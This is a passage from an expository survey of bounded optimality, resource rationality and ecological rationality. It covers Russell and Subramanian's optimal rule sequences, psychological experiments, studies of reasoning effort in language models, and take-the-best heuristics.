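A bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest score:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality maximizes the same score over all agent functions, including those that no program can produce in time. Bounded optimality differs only in restricting the search to the feasible set.

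This small change guarantees that some program meets the standard. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the top score. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and one or more of them would do best in tournaments against human grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

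Judging programs instead of actions can also change what an agent should do. Game theorists had found this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If unlimited reasoners play it a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. But Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player must be a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a bounded-optimality result with a limit on memory instead of speed.

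Russell has since concluded, more strongly, that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. In his view, there is no answer to the question of what an agent should do when it can't work out what it should do. We can only ask how to configure the agent so that it does best on average. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't require this conclusion, since someone who accepts the definition can still call an action rational in a derivative sense if a bounded-optimal program produced it.

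### Known deadlines, running meters and random interruptions

Russell and Subramanian proved their first results for a very simple agent. It faces a series of separate episodes, each of which ends when it acts. It has a set of ready-made decision rules, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the average reward for taking the action the rule recommends. The agent's program is a fixed list of these rules. The machine runs them in order and, when time is up or the list is finished, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed.

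If rule A has a quality of 0.3 and takes 2 seconds, while rule B has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, the better program depends on how much delay reduces the value of the result.

With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the agent has 6 seconds, it should run B alone, because running A first would leave too little time for B.

If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting this loss. At a loss of 0.05 a second, A is worth 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.20 and B is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The two are equal at about 0.067 a second, and A is better at higher rates.

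The interesting case is a deadline that arrives at a random time. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can act at once on its best completed advice. (They leave aside deadlines without a signal, as when a researcher keeps polishing a paper and doesn't know that a rival is about to publish.) If $T_i$ is the time when the $i$th rule on the list finishes, $Q_i$ is the best quality completed by then, and $P_d(t)$ is the chance that the deadline has arrived by time $t$, a list of $m$ rules is worth

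$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\big]\, Q_i$$

where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1, because the agent keeps its last answer until the deadline comes.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the agent runs A and then B, A finishes at 2 seconds and B at 7. The chance of an interruption between those times is 0.5, and the chance of a later one is 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. B alone finishes at 5 seconds and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and A alone is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

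| Program | Deadline known to be at 6 seconds | Each second costs 0.05 | Deadline random, 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| B alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Running A first delays B by two seconds, which cuts B's chance of finishing from 50 to 30 per cent and lowers the expected value by 0.10. But the agent can then fall back on A's answer during the five seconds that B is running, which raises the expected value by 0.15. In this example, a quick, mediocre rule is worth running first whenever its quality is above 0.2, even though its answer is useless to an agent that has time to finish B.

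Russell and Subramanian narrowed the search for the best list of rules by proving that some optimal list always runs from lower quality to higher and from faster to slower, and that adding a better rule at the end never does harm. With forty rules this still leaves about a trillion lists. Dynamic programming avoids checking each one, because the best way to continue is the same for all lists that reach the same rule at the same time. A table of the best value for each rule and finishing time yields the optimal list in a number of steps proportional to $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of rules and $L$ is the sum of their running times. For forty rules that take from 1 to 40 seconds, $n^2 L$ is about 1.3 million. When the random deadline follows a uniform or exponential distribution, the number of steps grows only as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

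So far the designer has known each rule's quality. Russell and Subramanian also considered an agent whose rules come from a learning algorithm, which estimates their qualities from training episodes. If each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with that running time, and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the program scores at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ below the optimum. For example, if the rules are within 0.02 and the estimates within 0.01, the gap is at most 0.04. These guarantees hold with high probability, which increases with more training. The designer still has to know the running times and how the deadline behaves.

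All these proofs apply to a narrow class of programs, those that run a fixed list of rules. The theorems do not cover an agent that briefly examines each problem before deciding which rule to run, and such an agent might beat the best fixed list. Russell and Subramanian had objected that Simon's analysis allowed no variation in the agent's structure, but their own proofs allow only the choice and order of the rules to vary.

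### Sorting the mail

To see what these methods could gain in practice, Russell and Subramanian simulated an automatic mail sorter. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if it hasn't sorted a letter or put it in a reject bin by the time the next one arrives. They based the example on a real system that used a single neural network on a chip.

In the simulation, a correctly sorted letter was worth 1, a misread one 0, and a rejected one something in between. The forty available networks had running times spread evenly from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds reads a fraction $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ of zip codes correctly, which gives 59 per cent for a one-second network, 83 per cent for a two-second network and 99 per cent for a five-second network. An additional rule took no time and recommended rejecting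 the letter. Letters arrived at random, and the average gap between them varied between runs.

They compared four programs:

- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, which Russell and Subramanian called the 50 per cent rule
- the network that would finish before the next letter 90 per cent of the time.

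The last three all started with the reject rule, so that an unfinished letter would not jam the machine.

The best sequence and the best single network both achieved the most per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7 per cent better with no extra computing power. The 90 per cent rule did badly when letters arrived three seconds apart or less, but roughly matched the best single network when the gap was more than four seconds. The 50 per cent rule kept up when the gap was two seconds or less, but fell far behind when the average gap exceeded five.

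In a second experiment, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between arrivals at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. This hardly affected the optimal sequence, and its lead over the best single network grew as arrivals became more erratic. They concluded that a limited agent facing unexpected demands should probably have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

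The sequence was bound to do at least as well as the other programs, because the algorithm chose from a list that included them all. The simulation adds only the size of the gain, 7 per cent, which depends on the assumed accuracy curve. Under that curve, every letter is equally hard to read. With real handwriting, a sorter might gain more by giving difficult letters extra time.

### As good as any rival on a faster machine

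Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a tiny improvement in one instruction could mean that the previous best program no longer qualifies. Algorithm theorists avoid the same problem by ignoring constant factors. They count it as progress to cut a sorting method's running time from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n \log n$, but not to save one machine instruction per step.

Russell and Subramanian defined asymptotic bounded optimality along the same lines. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest score that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times faster. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

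$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every rival } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

In other words, the program on a faster machine does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. Other versions of the definition use average scores instead of the worst case, or extra memory instead of extra speed. The definition speeds up the machine rather than giving the program more time because these programs control when they stop. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case in which only correct answers count and faster ones are worth more.

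The looser definition allows one universal program to handle any kind of time pressure. The program divides its time into slots that double in length, say 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and in each slot it runs the best program for a fixed deadline of that length. With rules A and B, neither rule finishes in 1 second, A is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and B is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs A twice, then B.

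The universal program needs a machine four times as fast to be sure of matching every rival. Suppose a rival on the ordinary machine acts after 5 seconds. The universal program's 8-second slot holds the best program for 8 seconds, which is at least as good as any that finishes in 5. Completing that slot takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of work, or 3.75 seconds at four times the speed. The same argument works for any time $t$. Rounding up to the next slot at most doubles the time, and the earlier slots together take less time than the last one, so the total is always less than $4t$. If the programs in the slots are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is correspondingly larger.

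For a deadline spread evenly over 0 to 10 seconds, the universal program scores 0.44 on the faster machine, compared with 0.30 for A-then-B on the ordinary one. On the ordinary machine it scores only 0.26, partly because it wastes two seconds running A a second time. Russell and Subramanian also tested a universal mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, it was faster and more accurate than the optimal programs at every arrival rate tested. A designer who already knows the arrival pattern gains nothing from the universal sorter, because the ordinary optimal program would do better on the same fast machine.

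A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks a random deadline, the program can stop then. But when each second has a cost, the program contains no information about how high that cost is. Russell and Subramanian solved this by giving the program an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that time cost would reach. At a cost of 0.05 per second, the best program is B, so the level is 0.5 and the universal program stops when it completes B. At 0.10 per second, the best program is A, so the level is 0.3 and the universal program stops after running A once.

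Here satisficing is part of a program that is provably close to optimal. But setting the aspiration level for a universal program requires already knowing how well the best program would do. Simon's house seller, whose aspiration level is the asking price, adjusts it by watching the offers and never has to know what the best policy would earn.

### What came of the programme

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in a real system, that people can build provably bounded-optimal programs, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be characterized as the study of bounded optimality. They were least sure of the third claim, which they said might or might not stand the test of time. They acknowledged that their own agents were very simple and that strict optimality would probably be hard to achieve with a larger range of programs. They also left open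 what bounded optimality implies for an agent that learns as it works and may have to rewrite its program as conditions change.

In 2017, Russell said that of his contributions from that period, he was proudest of bounded optimality and rational metareasoning. He still valued bounded optimality mainly because the definition "would necessarily have a solution". He also still recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments and finding the best program for those. The general idea reached many students through the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, which presents artificial intelligence as the study of rational agents or bounded rational agents.

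Later research has mostly concerned particular ways of using computing time well. Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* lists work on how to divide time between metareasoning and solving the problem, how to use idle time to prepare for future problems, and how to fetch material in advance over a slow connection. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) connects the subject to software that chooses and tunes learning methods automatically. These projects optimize choices within a given design, which is closer to Horvitz's choice among known strategies than to a search through every program a machine could run.

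Russell and Subramanian predicted that the details of optimal designs might be arcane and that learning would play a large part in discovering them. This fits current practice fairly well, since developers typically fix the structure of a neural network and let training find the rest of the program. But training doesn't prove that the result is the best program the machine could run, and developers rarely try to prove it.

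The idea also spread to psychology. In *Humans*, Griffiths describes resource rationality as closely related to Russell's bounded optimality. Russell notes that many people now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as evidence that the mind runs a very good program for its hardware. He says one can show this "if you make enough assumptions".

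## Resource rationality: explaining minds as making good use of limited computation

Bounded optimality began as a standard for building agents, and cognitive scientists use it to explain the human mind. They assume that evolution and learning have given the human brain a good program, work out what the best program would do, and check whether people do the same.

Resource rationality is attractive because it might explain why people depart from probability theory and expected utility in the dozens of ways psychologists have found. For example, people estimating a number tend to stay too close to their first guess. This is an error by the standard of the rational-agent ideal, but a good program might do the same when further adjustment takes time. Lieder (2020) proposes redefining human rationality as using strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources.

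Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) called the approach "computational rationality", in a paper of that title, because many people had come to associate "bounded rationality" with rejecting optimality altogether. They apply Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality to the mind, scoring programs by how well they perform in the environments to which people have adapted. Horvitz, Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum also wrote about computational rationality in 2015. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) count both groups' work as applications of bounded optimality to the mind, and call the shared principle resource rationality.

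Lewis and colleagues warn against confusing the computation needed to find the best program with the computation needed to run it. The scientist may need a great deal of computation to find the program, but the person being studied only has to run it.

### A price on thinking

Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy $h^*$ for a single decision or judgement as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_B} \Big( E\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h\big] - E\big[\text{cost}(h)\big] \Big)$$

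Here $\mathcal{H}_B$ is the set of strategies that brain $B$ can run, and $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the decision or belief that a strategy produces. The cost is an opportunity cost. For example, a person who spends an hour comparing phone contracts can't give that hour of attention to anything else.

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality has no separate penalty for thinking. They score an agent on everything that happens while its program runs, so slow thinking lowers the score only through what the agent misses. Lewis and colleagues do the same. Lieder and Griffiths also start without a penalty. In their definition, the best of all the minds a given brain could support is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. To avoid optimizing over a whole life, they divide it into episodes and subtract from each decision's utility the value of the time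 and attention it takes from later ones. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but the theorist has to assign a number to that value.

Lieder and Griffiths think that people don't solve the equation themselves, because evolution, development and learning have already solved it for most everyday decisions, and that the solution is often a simple rule. Because nobody has experienced every environment, they add a version of the equation that averages a strategy's score over all the environments a person might be in, given what that person's experience and evolutionary history have revealed. Even someone who meets this standard will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes overthink, because a strategy that is best on average can do badly in a particular case.

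Resource rationality allows any utility function, so it is not a standard for judging goals, but the best way to think depends on what a person's goals are. Lieder and Griffiths say that spending thousands of hours on astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who values new knowledge above all else, while someone who doesn't care about it may rationally keep serious misconceptions about the universe.

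Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that people have goals partly because goals save computation. An agent with unlimited computing power could score every possible outcome and would not need to pick one to aim for. A limited agent that chooses a goal can plan backwards from it and ignore most of the other possibilities. They leave the full argument to future work.

### What one more thought is worth

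Horvitz measures a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost. This measure applies to people's thoughts too. Suppose a player in a fast card game has to choose between two cards and can imagine how the round might go. Each of these mental samples favours the better card with probability 0.7. The better card earns 1, the other earns nothing, and each sample costs 0.05.

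With one sample, the player chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time and nets 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. With three samples and a majority vote, the chance of a correct choice is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

which nets 0.634 after paying for the samples. The two extra samples add 0.084 to the expected reward but cost 0.10, so their value is −0.016. Five samples net only 0.587, so one is the best fixed number.

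More thought is worthwhile when more is at stake. If the better card earned 2 instead of 1, five samples would be best, with a net payoff of about 1.42 compared with 1.35 for one sample.

A player who can adjust the number of samples along the way can do better still:

| Strategy | Chance of choosing correctly | Average number of samples | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.700 | 1 | 0.650 |
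| Three samples, majority vote | 0.784 | 3 | 0.634 |
| Five samples, majority vote | 0.837 | 5 | 0.587 |
| Sample until one card is two ahead | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.672 |

A player who considers only one computation at a time would never find the last strategy. A second sample can only agree with the first or produce a tie, so it is worth nothing on its own. It is worth taking because the player can then stop if the samples agree and continue if they don't. Choosing the best first computation can therefore require planning several computations ahead. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2005 model in which the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people avoid this planning by looking only one step ahead.

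The two-ahead rule is a simple version of the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick perceptual decisions. In that model, a person keeps a running total of how much the evidence favors one option over the other and stops when the total crosses a threshold.

### One and done

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used this kind of reasoning to explain a puzzle about human judgement. In many experiments, people's average answers closely match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who combines prior knowledge with new evidence as probability theory requires. Exact Bayesian reasoning is usually intractable. To work out how six variables cause one another, for example, an exact reasoner would have to consider more than three million possibilities. Statisticians get round this by drawing hypotheses at random, typically hundreds or thousands of them, with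 likelier ones coming up more often, but individual people seem to draw only one or a few.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. For each object, the share of people who chose a category was almost exactly what an ideal reasoner would predict after weighing every possible sorting rule. But individuals' answers across all seven objects looked as if each person had settled on one or a few rules instead of weighing them all, with more people settling on the likelier rules.

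In another experiment, people predicted durations, such as the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to ideal, but the spread of answers matched the spread of plausible baking times, as if each person had thought of one or a few cakes and based their answer on those.

Some psychologists had concluded that a person who uses only two samples isn't reasoning in a Bayesian way in any useful sense. Vul and colleagues replied that a person who makes many decisions may earn more in the long run by making each one quickly and imperfectly. Lieder and Griffiths summarize the result as showing that one sample is best when carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it. When actions take longer, an extra sample adds proportionally less to the total time. The point at which more samples become better depends on the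 problem. If time were the only resource the card player used, one sample would earn more per hour than three until playing a card took about 16 times as long as imagining a round.

This gives a second explanation for the experiments Simon cited, in which people guess X about as often as it comes up. Someone who recalls one past symbol and guesses it again will behave this way. Recalling three symbols and going with the majority would raise the share of correct guesses only from 58 to about 61 per cent. Lieder and Griffiths point out that people move towards always choosing the better option when the pay rises, as the sampling account predicts. This doesn't rule out Simon's explanation that people are looking for a pattern.

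### Experiments with people

In one set of experiments that Lewis and colleagues describe, participants had to name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a button in response to a visual pattern. They earned more money for fast responses but lost points if they pressed the button before speaking, so the ideal was to press just after speaking. Because human response times vary randomly, aiming for a very short gap risks pressing first, and the best gap depends on how variable the person's responses are.

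Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera calculated the best program for two simulated minds, one that could select only one response at a time and one that could select two at once. Across four experiments, the predictions accounted for an average of 89, 84, 77 and 85 per cent of the variation in second-response times (R²). The one-at-a-time mind fitted the data better, but both reproduced the slowing that people show when they do two tasks at once. The slowing alone therefore can't show which kind of mind people have, although many psychologists had taken it as a sign that people can select only one response at a time.

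A second experiment tested whether a change in pay would affect people's eye movements. Participants saw six four-letter strings in a row and had to say whether all of them were English words. Half of the lists contained one non-word. Three pay schemes put different weights on speed and accuracy, and pay depended only on the final button press. The best program has one threshold for how sure to be about a string before looking at the next, and another for how sure to be about the whole list before answering. It correctly predicts that people look at each string for longer when accuracy pays more, and that they look at common words for less time. When Lewis and colleagues removed the delays involved in moving the eyes from their simulated machine and calculated the best program again, the new program's predictions fitted people less well.

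Studies from 2017 and 2018 by Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder and others compared people's planning, step by step, with the best strategy. People achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time spent on them, but their planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. Both can be true because quite different strategies can score almost equally well. For example, the card player who always takes three samples gets 97.5 per cent of the payoff from taking one. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that someone is following the best strategy. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026), Callaway and colleagues extended this approach in 2022 with a model in which an agent switches between strategies according to their rewards and the processing they require.

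The same research led to a stronger test. Participants chose between bets and had to click to reveal each payoff. Researchers used a computer to derive the best strategy for cases with low stakes and one outcome much more probable than the rest. The strategy looks only at what each bet pays if the probable outcome occurs, and takes the first bet that pays enough. This is a form of satisficing that nobody had described before. A follow-up experiment found that people use it for the kind of problem where it is best. The theory came before the data, so nobody could have adjusted the theory's penalty for computation to match what people had done.

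Other results count against the idea that people make optimal use of their resources. In 2014, Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reported on simple perceptual judgements in which participants earn points for correct answers and can work at their own pace. They found that people collect too much evidence before answering and would earn more points by deciding sooner.

### Do language models think harder about harder problems?

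Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether these models reason longer when a question requires it.

Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, one designed for long reasoning and one for following instructions. Each of their 3,000 problems is like working out which two of several switches control a lamp. The model gets the rule relating the right pair to the lamp and a record of trials, each listing the position of every switch and whether the lamp was lit. There are three possible pairs with three switches and 120 with sixteen.

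A solver can take the pairs one by one and check each against the trials, or go through the trials one by one and cross off pairs that don't fit. The first method needs less memory, while the second can shrink a long list quickly. With three switches, the models mostly used the first method, but they moved towards the second as the number of switches grew. This shift was weaker when the lamp was lit if exactly one of the two switches was on, and in the Qwen models it almost disappeared. The difference makes sense because, if the lamp needs both switches on, a trial in which it lights rules out every switch that was off, along with every pair containing that switch. Under the exactly-one rule, a single trial can rule out pairs but not switches, so the solver has to keep track of a long list of pairs.

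The models also wrote more when there were more switches or trials, and when the problem used an exactly-one rule. R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect, while V3 got worse at exactly-one problems as the number of switches grew. When told to give only an answer, V3 failed almost immediately.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without an explicit reward for saving computation. The longer answers are weak evidence for this, because a program that always checks every pair would also write more when there are more pairs. The change of method is better evidence, but problem size explained only a modest part of it (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). Hu and colleagues also didn't calculate how much reasoning would have been best, so their results show that the models adapt to difficulty, but not whether they adapt by the right amount.

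Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, do compare effort with a minimum. They define waste as

$$\frac{C_{\text{actual}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest series of actions that reliably completes the task. A score of 4 means that the agent spent five times as much as it needed to. In their opening example, an agent has to replace one icon on a web page with the kind used beside it. It may spend several minutes rereading the icon library and the structure of the whole site before changing two lines.

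Yin and Feng tested policies for how much of a project to read before editing it, using 121 simulated software edits. One policy estimates how much of the project an edit involves, reads only that much, and reads more if a check fails. It completed every edit, matching the most successful standard policy, but cost 85 per cent less and used 91 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). It also cost 16 per cent less than a policy that already adjusted how much it read. Because the policies were simulated, the 85 per cent figure measures the waste of a policy designed to read too much, not the waste of the agents people use. In a smaller test, a live agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also read more than it needed, but to a lesser degree.

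They also cite Ares, a 2026 system that sets the level of reasoning separately for each step of a task. Its developers report similar success with up to 52.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens, which suggests that some agents could use much less computation by reasoning less about easy steps.

### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

The main criticism of resource rationality is that a theorist can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable limits. Suppose the card player takes five samples. This is a mistake if each sample costs 0.05, but five is the best fixed number if the theorist sets the cost at 0.02. The theorist can adjust the set of available strategies just as easily. Always taking one sample does worse than the two-ahead rule, but it becomes optimal if the theorist assumes that people can't keep count.

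Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made this criticism in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They noted that researchers assume limited time when studying decisions, limited storage when studying memory, and a limited number of variables when studying reasoning. They warned that so much freedom may leave theorists with "just-so" stories, and proposed using the same limit everywhere, the amount of information a mental process can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that one measure won't cover every limit, because some limits concern how much a mind can compute with information, not how much it can represent. They added that their method already requires theorists to measure the limits they assume, or at least to test them.

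Defenders accept part of the criticism. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that when a prediction fails, the theorist revises the account of the limits, so the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Lieder and Griffiths likewise call optimality a methodological device and agree that its successes can't prove that people are resource-rational. On this view, the experiments test theories about how the mind is limited. This is a reasonable way to do psychology, but it fits poorly with Lieder and Griffiths's statement, in the same article, that people's decision mechanisms appear to be surprisingly resource-rational.

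The best reply to the charge is that a theorist who fits a cost to one set of data must use the same cost for the next. If the card player takes five samples when the reward is 1, the cost of a sample must be between about 0.019 and 0.026. If the reward then doubles, the player should take nine or eleven samples for any cost in that range. If the player still takes five, that result refutes the theory, unless the theorist can give an independent reason why the cost has changed.

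Some of the experiments meet this standard better than others. In one study with tones and buttons, Howes, Lewis and Vera estimated the speed of each participant's mental processes from data other than the responses they wanted to explain, then used these estimates to explain a significant part of the differences between people. The eye-movement model had one adjustable number, the amount of noise in perception. Lewis and colleagues gave each competing model the noise level that suited it best, and the model with all the delays still fitted best. They also hold that a theorist should claim evidence for a limit only if an explanation without that limit fails.

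Modelers can also adjust the environment they assume. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that limits on the brain's capacity don't explain many ordinary failures of memory, and that bounded optimality explains very little about which tasks people find easy. Lieder and Griffiths agreed about the memory failures and suggested that human memory may be better suited to problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to memorizing ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it protects the theory by changing the environment in which memory is supposed to be optimal, and evidence about ancestral environments is harder to get than evidence about reaction times. Lieder and Griffiths admit that measuring people's limits remains difficult, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. At worst, they say, the approach could produce "slightly less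 unrealistic as-if explanations" than the standard models.

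## Ecological rationality: good decisions without an optimum

Resource-rational models keep the idea of a best way to decide, but take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten read Simon as proposing something more radical. In their view, nobody can work out the best choice in most decisions that matter, so a theory of good decisions has to work without an optimum.

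Selten told the magazine strategy+business that optimization is "a very attractive fiction". In a lecture, he argued that people cannot be Bayesian decision makers, because no polynomial-time method can check that their judgements are as consistent as the theory assumes. He saw bounded rationality as the study of procedures that do not optimize, such as searching for new options and adjusting aspirations.

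Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) gives a formal account of a model that he and Heinz Sauermann had published in 1962. Simon's satisficing had no rule for which aspiration level to lower first, and the model supplies one. According to Artinger and colleagues, Selten's agent ranks its goals and uses the ranking to decide which levels to adjust after examining each option. A job applicant who cares more about salary than commuting could relax the limit on commuting first, without putting a price on a minute of travel.

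Gigerenzer started from Simon's 1990 remark that the structure of the task environment and the agent's computing power together shape rational behaviour, like the two blades of a pair of scissors. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) explains that he introduced the term "ecological rationality" because some researchers had come to use "bounded rationality" to mean optimization under constraints and others to mean irrationality. On his view, whether a decision rule is rational depends on whether it fits the environment in which someone uses it.

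*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a ball. The player watches the ball and adjusts running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The player then reaches the place where the ball comes down without having to estimate its speed, its spin or the wind. The method works only if the ball is already high in the air.

### Risk and uncertainty

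Gigerenzer's case against the optimum depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, an agent knows all the options, everything that could happen and how probable each outcome is, as in roulette. The farmer who has two options and a 30 per cent chance of rain faces risk. Under uncertainty, the agent can't list everything that could happen. A firm launching a new product faces uncertainty, as does a farmer whose crop could catch a disease nobody has seen before.

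Many economists use "uncertainty" for an intermediate case, which Artinger and colleagues call ambiguity. The agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as with a slot machine whose odds are secret. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms, restricted the theory to "small worlds" in which the agent can foresee every possible state and consequence. He thought even planning a picnic could fall outside it.

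Under risk, the expected-utility sum identifies the best action, and no rule of thumb can beat it on average. Under uncertainty, the agent can't write the sum because some of its terms are missing. Milton Friedman thought this made no difference, since economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Gigerenzer replies that this deals with missing probabilities but not with events that nobody has conceived of. A defender of the ideal could add a catch-all possibility, "something else happens", and give it a probability, but the agent would also need to give it a utility, with little to base it on.

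In intractable problems such as chess, a best move does exist, but Gigerenzer thinks agents need simple rules there too.

### Take-the-best, step by step

The best-known rule from this research is take-the-best, which predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts that tend to go with a high score. A cue's validity is how often it is right when it favours one option over the other:

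$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{right predictions}}{\text{right predictions} + \text{wrong predictions}}$$

Someone using the rule checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that cue favours. If no cue separates the options, the person guesses.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate the rule with data from the 1980s on homelessness in American cities. These are their first three cues, in order of validity, for four of the cities:

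| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Low vacancy rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above-median temperature | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

To predict whether Chicago or New Orleans has more homelessness, a person following the rule first checks rent control. Neither city has it, so they check the vacancy rate next. Only Chicago's is low, so they stop there and correctly predict that Chicago has more homelessness. They never consider the temperature cue, which favours New Orleans. Someone who instead counted the cues favouring each city would find one for each and have to guess.

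Chicago and New York differ on rent control, so the rule stops at once and picks New York, which is wrong. Los Angeles and New York match on all three cues, so the result is a guess. Across the six pairs, the rule gets four right and one wrong, and guesses once.

### Why ignoring information can help

Resource rationality can explain why someone would stop at the first useful cue: checking the rest takes effort. Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the stronger claim that ignoring cues can make predictions more accurate, even when information and computation are free. Their argument uses a standard result from statistics:

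$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction, across many samples of data from the same source, and the true average. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

Suppose a new baker sells an average of 53 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 6, but doesn't know this yet. The baker could ignore the sales records and always predict 50. The squared bias is then 3² = 9, the variance is 0 and the noise is 6² = 36, so the expected squared error is 45. Or the baker could predict the average of sales so far. This has no bias, but after two days its variance is 36/2 = 18, which with the same noise gives an error of 54. The fixed guess is better until there are four days of data, when the methods are equal. After nine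 days the average is better, with an error of 40. The fixed guess has to be roughly right, since always predicting 40 would be worse than using a single day's sales.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted those days more closely, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted other days. The most flexible curves had also fitted random variation in the sample.

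Take-the-best reduces variance partly by ignoring how cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that re-estimates each cue's validity after accounting for the cues before it. The second version fits past data better, but it needs many more estimates from the same data. Take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment with strongly overlapping cues. It predicted worse in another where the cues were unrelated, although it had no bias there. Differences in variance accounted for almost all of the gap in both cases.

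Sometimes the later cues cannot change the answer. If three cues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together can't outweigh the first, so take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up the weights. The answers can differ with weights of 4, 3 and 2, because the second and third cues together outweigh the first. When Gigerenzer presented this result in 1996, Selten called it "a real breakthrough". But in the main test of take-the-best, only 4 of the 20 data sets had weights where the later cues combined could never outweigh an earlier one.

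### Twenty data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published that test in 1999. They compared take-the-best with tallying, which counts favourable cues, and with multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for each cue. The data sets covered subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates, with 11 to 395 items and 3 to 19 cues each. Each method learned from half of the items and then made predictions about the other half.

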